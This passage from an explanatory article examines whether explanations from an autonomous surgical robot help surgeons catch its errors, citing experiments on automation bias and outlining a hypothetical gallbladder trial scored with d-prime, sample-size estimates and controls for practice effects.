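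Withholding the robot's choice until the surgeon has made one independently may not improve the surgeon's decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested something close to this by giving people supporting information with or without a recommendation. People seemed to examine the information more closely when there was no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when it came with one. Asking the surgeon to mark the duct first may still be worthwhile, since surgeons know far more about ducts than the students in the study knew about unmanned vehicles, but this needs to be tested separately.

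### Checking an image match before drilling

The experiment closest to surgery concerns the X-ray matching that guides a robot's drill. The review by Cho and colleagues reports that, in the pelvis as in the spine, people could not reliably judge such matches from visualisations alone. In a follow-up, *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a network to accept matches with an average error below 2 mm and reject the rest. They then asked five people to judge matches by themselves, with the network's verdict, or with its verdict and an explanation. The explanation was a heat map and a statement of whether the network was certain.

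| Who judged the match | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the network's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The network alone | 76% |

Participants did well when the network was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. The explanation helped a little with some of the network's errors, but not overall. Participants still rated the version with the explanation as more helpful and trustworthy.

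Each person judged only 12 matches per condition, so the gap between 71% and 68.1% corresponds to roughly two judgements out of 60. The researchers chose engineers as participants because people like them might one day oversee such systems for a manufacturer. About 72% of the matches in the full set, which the researchers used to weight the results, were bad, so a person who rejected every match without looking would have been right about 72% of the time, more often than any of the three groups. A trial that reports only the percentage of correct decisions can therefore give a high score to a supervisor who doesn't check what the robot is doing.

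As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured whether explanations help surgeons stop an autonomous robot when they should, and only then. In *Unveiling the Algorithm*, Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) find that explainable AI has been validated more rigorously in fields with structured data, such as radiology, than in emergency general surgery or complex cancer surgery.

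### Trust the robot has not earned

Explanations raised trust in the Minecraft, unmanned-vehicle and X-ray experiments, although they did not make any of the machines more reliable. With explanations, people in the X-ray experiment were no better at judging the matches, and people in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues caught no more of the software's errors. An explanation can increase automation bias when the surgeon sees an outline and a reason, takes them as a sign that somebody has checked, and so checks less.

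Lopes and colleagues distinguish explainability, which belongs to a model and its display, from trustworthiness, which also depends on testing, maintenance and oversight. A fully transparent system can therefore still be a bad one. As Sanneman and Shah argue, a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. A trial can check this by asking surgeons to rate their trust after every run instead of once at the end. If they trust the robot just as much after a faulty run as after a sound one, the explanations are reassuring them without informing them of the faults.

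### A trial at the gallbladder

Suppose the makers of the gallbladder robot want to test its outlines and spoken reasons. They prepare 200 runs on a simulator, each about a minute long and covering the approach to one clip or cut. Every surgeon supervises 100 runs with explanations and 100 without. In each set, 80 runs are sound and 20 contain a planted fault, five of each kind:

- The robot has labelled the main bile duct as the cystic duct.
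- It is about to clip over a gallstone.
- It is about to cut although one clip does not reach across the duct.
- The jaws of the clip applier have caught tissue behind the duct.

The participants have to be real surgeons. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* notes that earlier work on robots that request help relied mainly on simulated supervisors, which don't get bored or defer to a robot that seems confident.

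One way to keep the runs comparable is to record the robot's behaviour in advance, as Jiang and colleagues did in their tunnel experiment. Everyone saw exactly the same events until they intervened. The simulation stopped at that point, and the researchers later ran it forward to see what the intervention would have achieved. However, all four scenarios contained a planned failure, so the researchers could not measure how often people would have intervened when nothing was wrong.

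Some sound runs should look slightly odd, for example with a clip placed 2 mm further along than most surgeons would choose. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly put harmless errors into 10% of the missions in which the advice was right, so that participants could not simply reject anything that looked unusual.

The explanations in the faulty runs must come from the robot's own software. When the robot mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, it will announce "Cystic duct" and outline the main bile duct in green. If the researchers instead wrote an explanation that revealed the error, they would be testing a robot that can detect its own mistakes.

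Everything else should stay the same in both conditions, including how long the surgeon has. Otherwise an announcement that comes 2 seconds early might help only by giving the surgeon 2 more seconds to react. Both groups should also get the same briefing. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment in which people relied on a robot more appropriately after training on the conditions in which it performed badly. If only the surgeons with explanations were told that the robot performs badly on inflamed gallbladders, it would be unclear whether the briefing or the explanations had helped.

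Before the trial, a panel of surgeons who won't take part should agree which runs need to be stopped and mark the last moment at which stopping would prevent harm. A stop after that moment counts as a miss, even if the surgeon had correctly recognised the duct. The researchers should also ask why the surgeon stopped, because a surgeon might stop a wrong-duct run over a loose grasper without noticing that the duct is wrong.

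### Scoring the stops

Suppose one surgeon produces these results.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs stopped | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Sound runs stopped | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Correct decisions | 88 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| *d′* | 2.1 | 1.8 |

With explanations, the surgeon catches two more faults, so a maker could truthfully advertise that missed faults fell by half. But the surgeon also stops three times as many fault-free runs. The explanations may have helped the surgeon recognise faults, or they may only have made the surgeon nervous.

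The measure *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") separates ability from nervousness. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each run gives the surgeon some degree of suspicion. Faulty runs usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two overlap. The surgeon stops the robot whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve in both kinds of run, and the two curves are equally wide, *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

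*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *H* is the share of faulty runs the surgeon stops, and *F* is the share of sound runs the surgeon stops. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. A *d′* of 0 means the surgeon can't tell faulty runs from sound ones.

- Without explanations: *d′* = *z*(80%) − *z*(10%) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- With explanations: *d′* = *z*(90%) − *z*(30%) = 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.81, before rounding each term

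The surgeon now stops more readily but is slightly worse at telling faulty runs from sound ones. If the surgeon had kept the original *d′* of 2.12 and only become more cautious, stopping 90% of faulty runs would have meant stopping 20% of sound ones, or 16 instead of 24. Telling the surgeon to "stop if in any doubt" might have caught the same two extra faults with eight fewer needless stops.

If a surgeon catches all 20 faults, *z*(100%) is infinite, so the formula can't be used. Tatasciore and colleagues use a common correction that replaces a perfect score with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, here 19.5 out of 20, and a score of zero with 0.5/*n*.

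The assumption that the curves are equally wide may also be wrong. Planted faults range from obvious to nearly invisible, so the surgeon's suspicion probably varies more in faulty runs than in sound ones. If it varied about 1.7 times as much, a change of threshold alone could produce both columns of the table, without any change in the surgeon's ability. The researchers can check this by asking the surgeon after each run how sure they were, which shows how the surgeon would have scored at several thresholds.

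Even a real fall in *d′* isn't enough to decide whether the explanations are worth having. Suppose 1% of runs are faulty in hospital use and the surgeon's rates stay the same. In 1,000 runs, a surgeon with explanations would catch nine faults instead of eight, but make 297 needless stops instead of 99. If each needless stop takes 30 seconds, preventing one more injury would add 99 minutes of operating time. Most patients would accept that, but the more cautious surgeon without explanations would also catch nine faults, with only 198 needless stops. The explanations would therefore still be the worse way to catch the extra fault. A surgeon is also unlikely to keep stopping 30% of sound runs for long.

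The trial should therefore report both stopping rates along with *d′*. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, *d′* rose from 1.81 to 2.15 although people caught hardly any more wrong advice. In the invented trial, *d′* falls although the surgeon catches more faults. A hospital can't estimate how many injuries to expect from a change in *d′* alone.

### How many surgeons the trial needs

One surgeon's results can't establish a difference this small. The approximate sampling variance of *d′* is

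*H(1 − H) / (n_f φ_H²) + F(1 − F) / (n_s φ_F²)*

where *n_f* and *n_s* are the numbers of faulty and sound runs, and *φ_H* and *φ_F* are the heights of the bell curve at *z(H)* and *z(F)*. This gives a standard error of 0.37 without explanations, 0.41 with them and 0.55 for the difference. The explanations appear to lower *d′* by 0.32, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 0.8.

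The trial would need about 24 surgeons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.32 if explanations affected all of them equally. But the effect will vary between surgeons, as the novices and experts in Minecraft suggest. If the standard deviation of that variation is 0.5, the trial would need about 44 surgeons. Each would spend well over three hours watching runs, so the researchers would have to spread the work over several sessions.

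About four-fifths of the statistical uncertainty comes from the faulty runs, because there are so few. With 40 faulty and 60 sound runs per condition, 16 surgeons would be enough instead of 24, if the explanations affect all surgeons equally. But surgeons who meet a fault in two runs out of five will constantly expect one, and the results will apply even less well to real operations.

### Rare faults and practice

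One fault in every five runs is already far more than a usable robot could make. Frequent faults keep surgeons alert, so the trial probably overstates how many they would catch in practice. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) discusses the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of signals over a long watch, and cites a meta-analysis in which the loss of sensitivity was greater on harder tasks. Telling two ducts apart under fat is hard, so surgeons supervising the robot may have a large loss.

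Testing with faults at a realistic rate is impractical. At a rate of 1%, a surgeon would have to watch 2,000 runs, or about 33 hours, in each condition to see 20 faults. The researchers could instead show each surgeon a long series of runs with a single fault near the end, and compare the share of surgeons in each group who catch it. They would need about 200 surgeons in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%.

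A smaller version is still worth running after the main trial. Forty surgeons are too few to show whether explanations reduce the drop in detection rate when faults are rare, but they could show that the rate drops. If only 20 of the 40 caught the single late fault, the true rate would probably lie between 35% and 65%, which would be clear evidence that the 80% from the main trial doesn't hold when faults are rare.

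Practice can also distort the comparison. Suppose surgeons' *d′* improves by 0.3 between the first 100 runs and the second 100, just from getting used to the simulator. If every surgeon had the explanations second, this improvement would hide almost all of the 0.32 loss, and explanations would seem to make no difference. Half the surgeons should therefore start with explanations and half without, as in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. It also helps to train surgeons before the scored runs and to use different runs, matched for difficulty, in the two conditions. Tatasciore and colleagues told participants after each mission whether they had been right. A surgical trial should not give this feedback during the scored runs, because it speeds up learning and surgeons rarely get it so promptly in hospital.

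Even when the order is balanced, a surgeon who learns from the explanations to check for the liver behind the two structures may keep checking after the explanations stop. That would be a benefit, but it would raise the score of the runs without explanations and make the explanations look less useful than they are. Comparing only each surgeon's first 100 runs avoids this problem but requires many more surgeons. Surgeons may also read every explanation in the first week and stop reading them by the third month, so the maker would have to repeat the test with surgeons who have used the robot for a while.
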